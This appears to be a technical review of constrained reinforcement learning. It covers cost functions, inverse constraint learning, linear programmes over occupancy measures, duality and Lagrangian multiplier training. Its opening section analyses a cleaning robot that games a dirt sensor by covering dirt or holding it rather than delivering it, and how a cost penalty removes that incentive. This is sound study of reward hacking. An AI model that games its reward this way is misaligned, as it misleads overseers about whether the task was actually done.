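| Final test episode | Sensor only | Sensor and cost |
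|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading (start 20, maximum 24) | 23 | 23 |
| Units delivered (maximum 4) | 0 | 2 |
| Cells covered | 2 | 0 |
| Total cost | 2 | 1 |

### An exact identity and what it depends on

The most interesting part of the work is an identity that holds for any policy in any episode:

proxy = true + cost

Here "proxy" is the total rise in the sensor reading, "true" is the number of deliveries and "cost" is the total cost. The proof goes through what can happen to a single unit of dirt.

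| Fate of the dirt | Proxy | True | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Covered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picked up, never delivered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Never touched | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the first number is the sum of the other two, so the identity also holds for the total over all four units. Osei's proof lists only the first three rows, but untouched dirt adds nothing to either side. The robot can carry only one unit, so a final cost of 1 covers anything it is still holding.

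So if a cap limits the total cost of every episode to K, the robot delivers at least proxy − K units in every episode, not just on average. The cap would have to block further covering or end the episode once the cost reached K. Osei leaves this to future work. The agent in the experiment had a fixed multiplier of 2 and no limit, so it is an example of the fixed penalty from the previous section. Its results provide evidence about the cost function but little evidence about constrained training.

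The identity also explains why the penalty works. If we ignore discounting, subtracting twice the cost from the proxy leaves the true reward minus the cost, so covering a cell is worse for the robot than leaving it dirty. With a multiplier of 1, the penalised reward would be exactly the true reward. Writing this cost is therefore another way of writing the true objective. It is still useful because the robot's controller can track when it covers a cell or holds dirt, so nobody has to look under the rugs to compute the cost.

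However, the fix was incomplete, even though Osei describes the final policy as free of both exploits. The second agent covered nothing, so its one unit of cost must come from dirt it was still holding at the end. The robot may have run out of time on its way to the bin, but discounting also weakens the penalty for holding on to dirt. With Osei's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that is 14 steps away is worth about 0.98, slightly less than the 1 the robot gains by picking the dirt up. Early in an episode, the robot's main incentive to deliver a unit is that it can then collect another.

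The first agent's numbers are also inconsistent. The reading rises by 3, from 20 to 23, but Osei's check of the identity lists a proxy of 2 and a cost of 2. A third unit that the robot picked up and kept would explain the reading, but then the cost should also be 3. This discrepancy doesn't affect the proof, but it casts doubt on the claim that the check confirmed it exactly.

The two agents also differed in more than the cost. The second one trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote those demonstrations, and deliveries fell back towards the level of the first agent. The agent therefore needed the demonstrations to deliver any dirt. Osei reports no agent that had the demonstrations without the cost, so nobody knows how much the cost added. The experiment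 used a single layout, so there is also no evidence that the result would hold in a different room.

Above all, the identity depends on knowing every exploit beforehand. Suppose the robot could also sweep dirt into a corner that the sensor doesn't cover. Each sweep would raise the reading by 1 with no delivery and no cost, so the identity would fail and the penalised agent would have an incentive to sweep. Osei could rule this out, having built the grid, but warns that the identity may not hold in environments where the outcomes don't separate so neatly. The gridworld supports the objection as much as the fix. A cost can remove the incentive for exploits once someone has listed them, but listing them all is the original specification problem.

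### Learning the cost from demonstrations

Designers can infer what is forbidden from the behaviour of people or agents who already respect the rule, instead of listing it themselves. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning takes a reward function and a set of demonstrations, and produces a cost function that explains why the demonstrators passed up some of the reward.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the constraints that make the demonstrations most likely. Such methods assume that a demonstrator picks among the allowed paths with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their reward. The delivery robot's short route earns 10 and its long route 6. If both were allowed, a demonstrator would take the long route with probability e⁶ / (e⁶ + e¹⁰), or about 1.8%. Ten long routes in a row would then be almost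 impossible, but they are certain if the floor is forbidden. A learner that sees ten long routes should therefore conclude that something about the short one is forbidden.

In a large task, nobody can enumerate the paths, so the learner has to discover the tempting ones by training. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, do this in a loop:

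1. Train a policy on the reward alone, with the cost set to zero.
2. Compare how often the policy and the demonstrators encounter each of a set of features, which a neural network computes from the state and action.
3. Raise the cost weight of features that the policy encounters more often than the demonstrators do, and lower it, though never below zero, for features it encounters less often.
4. Train the policy again on the reward minus the new cost, and go back to step 2.

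They tested it on simulated robots that were forbidden from earning reward in the easiest way, such as by running in the direction that suits the robot's body. With a well-chosen setting, three of the five robots violated no constraints in testing. A swimming robot violated one in 0.2% of steps and a pole-balancing robot in 11%. Each test episode ended at its first violation, so these rates aren't comparable with a usual cost limit. The learned policies still did worse than the demonstrators in many of the tasks.

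Nothing keeps the loop's first policy within the constraint, so this method needs a simulator or a place where violations do no harm. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, remove that need. Their method, CF-KKT, fits a model of the robot's motion to safe demonstrations. It then makes small random changes to the demonstrated actions, uses the model to predict the resulting runs, and keeps those that score higher than the original. If the demonstrator was optimal, each of these runs must break the constraint, since no safe run could score higher. CF-KKT uses them as examples of unsafe behaviour without having a real robot carry them out.

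In four simulated mazes, the unsafe region learned by CF-KKT had an average overlap of 0.71 with the true one, where overlap is the area in both regions divided by the area in either. The best earlier method averaged 0.43, even though it also had data from policies that may have broken the constraint. On five simulated robots, CF-KKT reduced violations by 35% to 97% relative to that method. A walking ant robot broke the constraint in 0.28% of steps, down from 8.75%. In two harder tasks, the rates were 1.53% and 1.76%. A designer who wanted to keep violations to 1% of steps could therefore use the learned cost for the ant but not for the two harder tasks.

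### What the demonstrations leave undetermined

These results depend on knowing the reward. If the long route earned 10 and the short one 6, choosing the long route ten times would be no evidence about the floor. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) notes that many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. Most methods therefore assume a known reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) had already pointed out that when a constraint is modelled as a penalty, it is unclear whether a person made a detour to avoid the penalty or because the detour served the task, so the learned penalty may not carry over to a task with other goals.

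Demonstrations of several tasks help to separate the rule from the goals, because the goals change while the rule stays the same. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, look for a single constraint that fits all of the tasks, again with known rewards. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, require neither known rewards nor optimal demonstrators, but assume that each cost is a weighted sum of known features. A policy's cost return then depends only on how often it encounters each feature, and if every demonstrated policy is within the limits, so is every mixture of them. The learner can therefore safely pursue a new reward with any policy whose feature frequencies match such a mixture. However, it won't try behaviour outside these mixtures, even when that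 behaviour is safe.

People may also differ in what they want. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sorts the demonstrations into groups with similar preferences, and learns a reward for each group and constraints that all the groups share.

Even from perfect demonstrations with a known reward, a learner can't tell whether a constraint forbids only states where failure has happened or also states where it has become inevitable, such as driving towards a tree too fast to stop. A safe driver avoids both. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that the two constraints lead to the same optimal policies. Under ideal conditions, the learner recovers the larger set, which includes the states where failure is inevitable.

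That set depends on the vehicle. In their experiment, simulated cars had to drive around a circular obstacle, and the learned unsafe region was larger for a car that turned and changed speed slowly than for an agile one. An agile car that inherits the slow car's constraint will avoid places where it would be safe. Giving a slow car the constraint from a very agile one is less of a problem, because that constraint covers little more than the obstacle itself and the slow car can learn in training how early to turn. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint for each of several vehicles and keeping only the region that all of them avoid, but they have not tried it.

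This qualifies the idea that prohibitions carry over, although that idea has some direct evidence. Baert and colleagues used the cost they had learned from the ant robot to train an ant with two disabled legs, as well as a simple wheeled-style point robot with a different reward. It worked slightly better than the cost from one earlier method and much better than those from two others. However, they acknowledge that current benchmarks mostly use simple constraints, often just on where a robot may go, and such constraints should be among the easiest to transfer.

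Methods that infer a constraint from forgone reward also miss rules that the demonstrators had nothing to gain by breaking. If striking a person never helps anyone assemble a product, safe demonstrations of the assembly give no evidence of a rule against it. The learned cost is still good enough for that job, because the robot has nothing to gain from striking anyone either. But it offers no protection in the next job, where the arm's quickest path may run through the place where a colleague is standing. If a designer can name such a rule in advance, it is safer to write its cost by hand.

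## Solving a small problem exactly

Once a designer has specified the cost and its limit, a computer can find the best feasible policy for a small problem without any training. It needs the transition probabilities P and a list of states short enough to go through one by one. The exact answer is useful even to someone who plans to train a neural network, because training code that can't get close to a known optimum on a small problem is unlikely to do better on a large one.

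### The occupancy measure

The return depends on the policy in a complicated way, because changing the action in one state changes how often the agent reaches all the others. The calculation becomes much simpler if we describe a policy by where it spends its time. The occupancy measure of a policy π is

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) · [Pr(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ · Pr(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² · Pr(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …]

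where Pr is the probability under π when episodes start from μ. The factor 1 − γ makes all the values add up to 1, so x(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. With an unbounded horizon, the discounted violation rate from the previous section is the sum of x over the pairs where the behaviour occurs.

Multiplying each pair's share by its reward or cost and adding up gives the two returns:

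J_R(π) = Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a) / (1 − γ)

J_C(π) = Σ x(s, a) · c(s, a) / (1 − γ)

The return and the cost return are both linear in the occupancy measure x, so averaging two occupancy measures averages their returns and cost returns in the same proportion. Averaging the policies' action probabilities doesn't have this effect. Suppose a robot crosses the forbidden floor only if it turns right at two junctions in a row. One policy always turns right and crosses in every episode, while another always turns left and never crosses. The average of their cost returns corresponds to crossing in half of episodes, but a policy that turns right with probability one half at each junction crosses in a quarter of them.

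### The linear programme

An agent can't spend time in a state without getting there, so only some sets of numbers are occupancy measures. The condition for each state s is a flow constraint:

Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) · μ(s) + γ · Σ x(s′, a′) · P(s | s′, a′)

The left side is the share of time in s. On the right, the first term comes from episodes that start in s, and the second from transitions into s, including those where the agent stays put. For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and a robot always starts at a dock, reaches a junction one step later and never returns to either. The dock's share is then 0.1 and the junction's is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

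Any non-negative numbers that satisfy all the flow constraints are the occupancy measure of some policy. The designer can therefore search over x instead of over policies:

maximise Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a)

subject to

- the flow constraint for every state s
- Σ x(s, a) · c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) · d
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

This is a linear programme, which standard software solves reliably. Each further cost adds one constraint with its own limit. If no policy can meet all the limits, the solver reports that.

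The factor 1 − γ in front of d is easy to forget. *Linear Programming Methods* (2009), a chapter of lecture notes, sets a limit on the discounted total cost and then applies the same limit to Σ x · c without multiplying it by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, that would make the limit a hundred times looser than intended.

The solution is a table of x values, and the policy follows from it by division:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σₐ′ x(s, a′)

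If the agent never visits s, the denominator is 0 and any action works there. A policy of this form depends only on the current state. Every policy, even one that depends on the full history of the episode, has an occupancy measure, and the division turns that measure into a memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure. The memoryless policy therefore has the same return and cost return as the original.

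The programme has one unknown for each state-action pair. A grid of 10,000 cells with five actions has 50,000 unknowns, which is manageable. The Safety-Gymnasium task with 28 sensor readings would have 10²⁸ states even if each reading had only ten levels, so the designer has to train a policy instead. The reward and the costs also need to share a discount factor, since each discount factor gives a different occupancy measure.

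### The delivery robot's optimum

The delivery robot makes one decision per episode, so γ can be 0, and the flow constraint reduces to x(short) + x(long) = 1. The programme is to maximise 10 · x(short) + 6 · x(long) with x(short) at most 0.3. The short route earns 4 more than the long one, so the robot should take it as often as the limit allows. The solution is x(short) = 0.3 and x(long) = 0.7, so the robot takes the short route with probability 0.3, for an expected return of 7.2.

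Solving the programme for other limits gives a best return of 6 + 4d for any limit d between 0 and 1. This formula helps in judging a trained policy. A policy with a return of 7.6 exceeds its allowance, because the robot can only earn that much by crossing the floor in four deliveries out of ten. A return of 7 with a cost return of 0.25 is the best possible for that cost, and leaves a little of the allowance unused. In larger problems, a policy can use its whole allowance and still earn less than the optimum, which suggests a problem with the training.

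### When the best policy has to randomise

The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári gives a slightly richer example in a blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). It has two states, left and right. In the left state the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1. In the right state it can only stay, which also earns 1. Moving right has a cost of 1, staying in the right state has a cost of −1, and the limit is 0. Szepesvári sets γ to 0, so only the first step counts.

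Let β be the probability of starting on the left and p the probability of staying there. Then

J_R = β(1 − p) + (1 − β)

J_C = β(1 − p) − (1 − β)

The cost return is at most 0 when p is at least (2β − 1)/β. Since staying earns nothing, the best p is the smallest feasible one. With β = 0.8, the agent should stay with probability 0.75, which gives a return of 0.4. The only feasible deterministic policy always stays, and it earns 0.2.

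The best policy also depends on where episodes start. With β = 0.6, the agent should stay with probability 1/3, and with β at or below 0.5 it should always move. If a team finds the policy for β = 0.6 in a simulator, but the real system starts on the left 80% of the time, the cost return rises from 0 to about 0.33 even though the policy is the same. This happens because the policy relied on negative costs from episodes that start on the right, and fewer episodes now start there.

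The number of limits bounds how much an optimal policy needs to randomise. If a linear programme has an optimal solution, it has one at a corner of its feasible region, where the number of positive unknowns is at most the number of constraints (not counting x ≥ 0). With K limits, there are K constraints plus one flow constraint per state. Every state the agent visits needs at least one action with a positive share, so at most K additional actions can have positive shares. With one limit and 10,000 states, some optimal policy therefore randomises in at most one state, between two actions.

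*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves the same bound for discounted problems with infinitely many states. With K constraints, some optimal policy uses at most K more actions than a deterministic policy. For undiscounted problems whose episodes end, *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2024) shows that, under mild conditions, a mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic policies is optimal. With one constraint, a delivery robot could therefore randomly pick one of two deterministic policies at the dock and follow it for the whole trip.

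### The best multiplier and the duality gap

Another way to solve the problem is to move the limit into the objective. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

where the multiplier λ is zero or positive. For any fixed λ, the term λ · d is a constant, so maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty of weight λ. If the delivery robot takes the short route with probability p, its Lagrangian is 6 + 4p − λ(p − 0.3). Let g(λ) be the largest value that any policy can reach.

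| λ | Best policy for this λ | g(λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always short | 10 |
| 2 | Always short | 8.6 |
| 4 | Any mixture | 7.2 |
| 6 | Always long | 7.8 |

A feasible policy has J_C at or below d, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its return. Therefore, g(λ) is at least as large as the best feasible return for every λ. The lowest g(λ) is the tightest of these bounds, and the duality gap is the difference between it and the best feasible return. For the robot, the lowest value is 7.2, at λ = 4, and the gap is zero. At this λ, each route's return minus its penalty is 6, and λ · d adds the remaining 1.2. The best multiplier is also the rate at which the best feasible return increases with d, so raising d from 0.3 to 0.4 would increase the robot's best return by 0.4.

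A zero gap, also known as strong duality, is guaranteed when an optimisation problem is convex and meets some mild conditions. Constrained reinforcement learning isn't convex in the policy, as the two-junction example suggests. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is zero anyway, including for continuous states and actions, under three assumptions:

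- The reward and the costs are bounded.
- Some policy meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition).
- The agent can choose from all randomised policies, not only those that a particular network can represent.

Their proof averages the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits. Some policy has this average as its occupancy measure, so its return and cost return are the averages of the two policies' returns and cost returns. The best return at a limit halfway between the two is therefore at least halfway between the two best returns. This makes the best return a concave function of the limit, which together with Slater's condition implies that there is no gap. Altman (1998) had already shown, under suitable conditions, that there is no gap for problems with a countable number of states.

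The third assumption fails for real networks. Paternain and colleagues show that the gap then grows at most in proportion to ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures how far the network's action probabilities may be from the ones it should produce. At γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies ε by 100. They argue that a flexible enough network makes the gap negligible, but acknowledge that most networks in use output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. Such a network can't steer left 30% of the time and right 70% of the time. Its closest approximation may often steer somewhere in between, where it would hit a pillar if one stood in the middle.

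The result also requires a single, fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) works through a small problem in which a transition probability is known only to lie within a range, and the policy has to handle the worst case. The gap is positive in this problem and shrinks to zero when the range narrows to a single value.

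### Why the best multiplier is not enough

Ordinary reinforcement learning with the best λ may not solve the constrained problem. A policy that maximises the Lagrangian at that λ isn't necessarily feasible, and even if it is, it may not earn the best return. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) states that training with a multiplier is guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy, given infinite data, because the duality gap is zero. That doesn't follow, because a zero gap means only that the best feasible return equals the lowest g(λ).

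The delivery robot shows both failures. At λ = 4, every policy has a Lagrangian of 7.2. One of these policies crosses the floor on every delivery, which puts its cost at more than three times the limit. Another never crosses and earns a reward of only 6. As with a fixed penalty, any other λ makes one of these two the only best policy.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) state in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that every solution of the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian at the best multiplier, but that other policies may maximise it too. A maximiser is a solution only if it also meets every limit and exactly reaches any limit whose multiplier is above zero. If the maximiser is unique, it meets both conditions, so the shortcut works.

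The shortcut always fails when the constrained problem has only randomised solutions. With λ fixed, some deterministic policy always ties with the randomised solution, so optimising the Lagrangian doesn't single out the randomised one. Szepesvári calls this mistake the scalarization fallacy and compares it to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each move with probability 1/3, every strategy has the same expected result, including always playing rock. But if the opponent can react, only the even mixture is safe. In a constrained problem, the multiplier acts as the opponent and would rise if the agent always took the short route.

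With more constraints, every policy can tie. In an example by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, an agent moves between a base and two regions. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much as possible at the base. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can return to the base or stay. Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability is optimal, and the agent then spends exactly a third of its time in each place. But the best multipliers are both 1, so a step is worth the same wherever the agent is, and every policy maximises the Lagrangian. Knowing the multipliers therefore doesn't help the agent choose its actions.

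The 2019 paper, which has the same four authors as the 2021 paper, described the constrained and fixed-weight problems as equivalent, in the sense that both trace out the same trade-offs between reward and cost. They do, but this does not give a way to pick a policy. The 2019 experiment was also unlikely to expose the difference between the two problems. An agent had to reach a goal across one of two bridges while staying off the shorter, unsafe one with 99% probability, and it learned to use the safe bridge. The best policy should still take the unsafe bridge in 1% of episodes, but that is almost the same as always taking the safe one.

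Multipliers are still useful, because the average cost over many episodes can meet the limit as long as the multiplier keeps being updated. But if someone stops the updates and deploys only the last policy, that policy may not meet the limit on its own.

### The objection to rolling dice

Even when the optimal policy is known, an organisation may not want to deploy it, because it chooses some actions at random. Szepesvári gives the example of a website that randomly chooses what each customer sees, which raises questions of accountability, reproducibility and explainability. A self-driving car that changes lanes at random is even harder to defend. Recording the random numbers makes a decision reproducible, but it doesn't explain to a customer, or to someone who slipped on the waxed floor, why this was one of the three times in ten.

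One answer is to replace chance with a schedule. The robot could take the short route on the first, fourth and seventh of every ten deliveries, which gives the same averages and lets people know when to keep clear. The agent needs at least a counter to follow such a schedule. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that a rotation of this kind is optimal for long-run averages with a single constraint, provided every deterministic policy settles into one set of recurring states. For discounted problems, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that there is an optimal policy that randomises only up to some step and then follows a fixed, deterministic rule.

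The other option is to accept a lower return and look for the best deterministic policy. How much return this loses depends on the limit and the available routes. The two-route robot's return drops from 7.2 to 6. With a limit of 0.99, it would drop from 9.96 to 6, which is almost the whole difference between the robot's best and worst policies. With the third route across the corner of the floor, it drops only from 8.13 to 8, a loss few operators would notice.

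Finding that policy can be much harder than solving the linear programme. Feinberg (2000), in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, proved that the task is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast general solution. The proof uses one of these problems, finding a round trip through a network that visits every place exactly once.

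In a four-place example of the construction, the agent receives 1 each time it leaves the starting place, and γ is 1/2. A deterministic policy that depends only on the current place either never returns to the start, for a total of 1, or returns every m steps, for a total of 1/(1 − γᵐ), which is about 1.14 for m = 3 and 1.07 for m = 4. Two constraints, an upper and a lower bound, can require the total to equal its value for m = 4. Any deterministic policy of this kind that meets them makes a round trip through all four places, so even checking whether a feasible one exists is as hard as finding the trip. A randomised policy can sometimes reach the same total without such a trip, for example by mixing a three-step trip with never returning. If randomness is allowed, solving the linear programme shows whether a feasible policy exists.

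With a single limit on the expected cost, finding a feasible deterministic policy is easy, because the designer can simply minimise the cost. Finding the best one is still NP-hard, but McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, showed how to get as close to it as desired in a reasonable time. His method reverses the problem and looks for the lowest cost at which the agent can still earn a given return. It adds to each state the return that the agent still has to earn from there. When the agent acts, it also sets a target for every state it might reach next, and the average of these targets must be high enough to meet the current one. Rounding the targets keeps their number manageable, at the price of a slightly lower return but without breaking the limit. The method covers tasks of a fixed length, and the policy has to remember its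 current target. With two or more expected-cost limits, finding any feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard again. (Limits that must hold throughout every possible episode are hard even with one state and two actions, according to *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023).)

For robots with continuous actions, Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, train a policy with random noise added to its actions or its parameters, then switch the noise off for deployment. A designer should measure the cost return again after removing the noise, because the deployed policy is not the one that met the limit in training. They prove that this method converges to the best deterministic policy under assumptions about the shape of the learning problem that are hard to check for a large network.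 An earlier method they discuss learns a deterministic policy directly, but the number of samples in its guarantee grows as 1/ε¹⁸, where ε is the acceptable error, so halving the error would take about 260,000 times as much data.

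## Training with a multiplier that adjusts itself

For problems beyond the reach of the linear programme, most practitioners train a neural network policy with a primal-dual method, which improves the policy and adjusts the multiplier in turn. ("Primal" refers to the policy and "dual" to the multiplier.) The standard version repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record rewards and costs separately.
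2. Average over the episodes to estimate the return J_R and the cost return J_C.
3. Train the reward critic and the cost critic on the new data.
4. Update the policy to increase J_R − λ · J_C, with λ held fixed.
5. Set λ to max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)).

The number α is the multiplier's step size. With α = 0.01 and a limit of 25, a cost return of 35 raises λ by 0.1 and a cost return of 15 lowers it by 0.1. Taking the maximum with 0 prevents a negative λ, which would reward the agent for incurring costs.

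The limit appears only in step 5. In step 4 the agent faces an ordinary problem with a fixed penalty, so any standard algorithm works. A common choice is PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which discourages large changes to the policy at each update. This combination is usually called PPO-Lagrangian.

### How the cost critic assigns blame

The multiplier is a single number for the whole task, so it can't tell the agent which action to change. That information comes from the cost critic. After each step, training moves the critic's estimate for the state s towards

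c + γ · V_C(s′)

which is the cost just incurred plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Suppose a robot turns right at a junction, drives along a narrow aisle and enters the forbidden floor, where it incurs a cost of 1. At first only the estimate for the last position in the aisle rises, because only that step had a cost. On later passes the position before it has a costly successor, so its estimate rises too. With γ = 0.99, the estimates settle at 1 for the last step before the floor, 0.99 for the step before that and 0.98 for the right turn itself.

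If turning left incurs no cost and the policy turns right half the time, the junction has a cost value of 0.49, as in the earlier example. The right turn then has a cost advantage of 0.49 and the left turn one of −0.49. In the aisle, where the robot has no room to turn round, every action leads to the floor, so every cost advantage is 0. The policy update therefore changes how often the robot turns right at the junction but not how it drives in the aisle, even though the cost arrived at the end of the aisle.

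The update then uses the combined advantage A_R − λ · A_C, where the multiplier λ sets how much the cost advantage counts against the reward advantage. For the delivery robot that chooses between two routes by tossing a fair coin, the short route's combined advantage is 2 − 0.5λ. This is 1.5 at λ = 1, so the robot should take the short route more often, and −1 at λ = 6, so it should take that route less often.

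A designer can also train one critic on the penalised reward r − λc, as in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018). This uses one fewer network, but the critic's estimates become outdated whenever λ changes. For the coin-tossing robot, a single critic trained at λ = 0.7 predicts 8 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 7.65 at the start. If λ rises to 4.2, the correct value is 5.9, which the critic has to learn from new experience. With separate critics, the learner can recombine 8 and 0.5 using the new weight. Roy and colleagues used a separate critic for each constraint for this reason.

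### A trace of the multiplier

The delivery robot shows how the algorithm behaves without noise. Suppose α = 1, λ starts at 0, and the robot uses only the better route in each round, choosing the long one if they tie. The short route is worth 10 − λ and the long one 6. A round on the short route raises λ by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and a round on the long route lowers it by 0.3.

| Round | λ during the round | Route |
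|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0, 0.7, 1.4, 2.1, 2.8, 3.5 | Short |
| 7 | 4.2 | Long |
| 8 | 3.9 | Short |
| 9 to 11 | 4.6, 4.3, 4.0 | Long |
| 12 | 3.7 | Short |
| 13 and 14 | 4.4, 4.1 | Long |
| 15 | 3.8 | Short |
| 16 | 4.5 | Long |
| 17 | 4.2 | Long, as in round 7 |

From round 7 on, training repeats the same cycle of ten rounds. The robot takes the short route in three of them, so its average cost is 0.3 and its average reward is 7.2, exactly the optimum from the linear programme. But no single round has the optimal policy. In seven rounds the robot leaves its cost allowance unused, and in the other three its cost return is more than three times the limit. Someone who stops training and deploys the latest policy gets one of these two suboptimal policies.

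The robot overshoots its limit in the first six rounds, crossing the floor six times when its allowance is 1.8 crossings, and it never makes up for the excess of 4.2. Each round adds α times the violation to the multiplier, so the multiplier is a running total of the excess, scaled by α. As long as λ never reaches 0, the average cost return over T rounds exceeds the limit by exactly λ/(αT), where λ is the final value. Since λ stays near 4, this gap goes to zero as training continues. After 1,006 rounds the robot has crossed the floor 306 times (30.4% of rounds).

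A smaller step size makes the overshoot worse. With α = 0.1, the robot takes the short route 58 times in a row before λ passes 4. Afterwards λ stays between 3.97 and 4.07. This looks like convergence on a plot, but the policy still switches between always crossing and never crossing.

Most guarantees for primal-dual methods therefore hold on average. They apply to a mixture policy, which stores the policies from all rounds and picks one at random for each episode. In *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object that this takes a lot of memory and that any one of the stored policies may violate the constraints badly. Practitioners usually deploy the final policy instead and give up the guarantee. Guarantees for the final policy, known as last-iterate convergence, are much harder to prove.

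### Why costs overshoot and oscillate

A neural network changes only a little in each update, so its cost return oscillates smoothly instead of jumping. Suppose the robot's share of short routes, p, is above 0.3. The multiplier λ rises until p gets back down to 0.3. By then λ is well above 4, so p keeps falling. The multiplier then falls until p climbs back to 0.3, and by that point it is too low to stop p from rising further.

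Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern from control engineering. The multiplier reacts only to the accumulated error, which makes it an integral controller, and a badly tuned integral controller oscillates, with the control lagging the error by a quarter of a cycle. They found overshoot or slowly fading oscillation in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried.

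Their analysis, which builds on work by Platt and Barr from 1988, treats training as continuous motion. Let x be the policy's parameters, g(x) the cost return minus the limit, and f(x) the negative of the return. Then

ẍ + Aẋ + α · g(x)∇g(x) = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This equation has the same form as that of a mass on a spring. The last term pulls x back towards the limit, and A acts as friction. If A is positive definite, the oscillation dies out and x settles on a policy that meets the constraint. The friction comes from the curvature of the return and the cost return. In the delivery robot's case both are linear in p, so there is no friction and the oscillation never dies out.

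### Slow multiplier updates

The classical remedy is to let the policy adapt before the multiplier λ changes much. In RCPO, the algorithm of Tessler and colleagues, the critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest of all. Their convergence proof requires all the step sizes to shrink over time, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The step size for λ must also become negligible compared with the policy's. λ is then practically constant while the policy adapts, and the policy has effectively finished adapting by the time λ changes noticeably.

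Under these conditions RCPO converges with probability 1 to a feasible policy, provided that an agent trying only to reduce its cost can never get stuck at an infeasible one. This is plausible for a robot with a limit on average torque, because it can always reach zero torque by relaxing its motors. The theorem doesn't guarantee the best feasible policy. Updating λ slowly also isn't enough to make the two-route robot settle, as the trace with α = 0.1 shows. Such proofs usually assume that the best policy changes smoothly with λ, but this robot's best policy changes abruptly from one route to the other.

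Tessler and colleagues tested RCPO on six simulated robots with an average torque limit of 25%. They compared it with fixed weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100.

| Robot | RCPO torque | RCPO reward | Best reward with a fixed weight that met the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 24.0% | 73 | 12 |
| Walker | 25.2% | 592 | 3,364 |
| Hopper | 26.0% | 1,139 | 866 |
| Humanoid | 24.3% | 606 | None met it |
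| Half-cheetah | 26.7% | 1,547 | −0.4 |
| Ant | 15.2% | 1,032 | 1,012 |

RCPO finished slightly over the limit on three robots. The walker result counts most against it, because the best fixed weight there was 0. An agent with no penalty used only 24.6% torque and earned almost six times as much reward as RCPO. RCPO may have done worse because λ rose during an early period of high torque and then fell too slowly. The other rows favour RCPO, but the comparison is weak because it included only four fixed weights, with the non-zero ones at least a factor of a thousand apart.

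The experiments also depart from the theory. The proof requires the critic to learn fastest, then the policy, then the multiplier. The multiplier's learning rate was 600 times smaller than the policy's, which fits that order, but the critic's was half the policy's when it should have been larger.

### Controlling the multiplier with more than its history

Stooke and colleagues point out that a slow multiplier may allow many violations before the penalty takes full effect. Their alternative is PID control, which engineers use in everything from thermostats to aircraft. It computes λ from three quantities:

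λ = max(0, K_P · Δ + K_I · I + K_D · ∂)

- Δ = J_C − d is the current violation (proportional control).
- I is the running sum of violations, never allowed below 0 (integral control).
- ∂ is the increase in J_C since the last update, or 0 if it fell (derivative control).

Setting K_P and K_D to 0 gives the standard method. The proportional term raises the penalty as soon as costs exceed the limit and withdraws it as they fall, so the penalty no longer peaks too late. In the spring equation, it adds friction in the direction in which the cost changes, which is enough to make a gradually learning delivery robot settle at p = 0.3. The derivative term reacts to rising costs even while they are below the limit, which can prevent the first overshoot. The integral term is still needed because the other two vanish once the cost is steady at the limit, which would leave the robot with no penalty.

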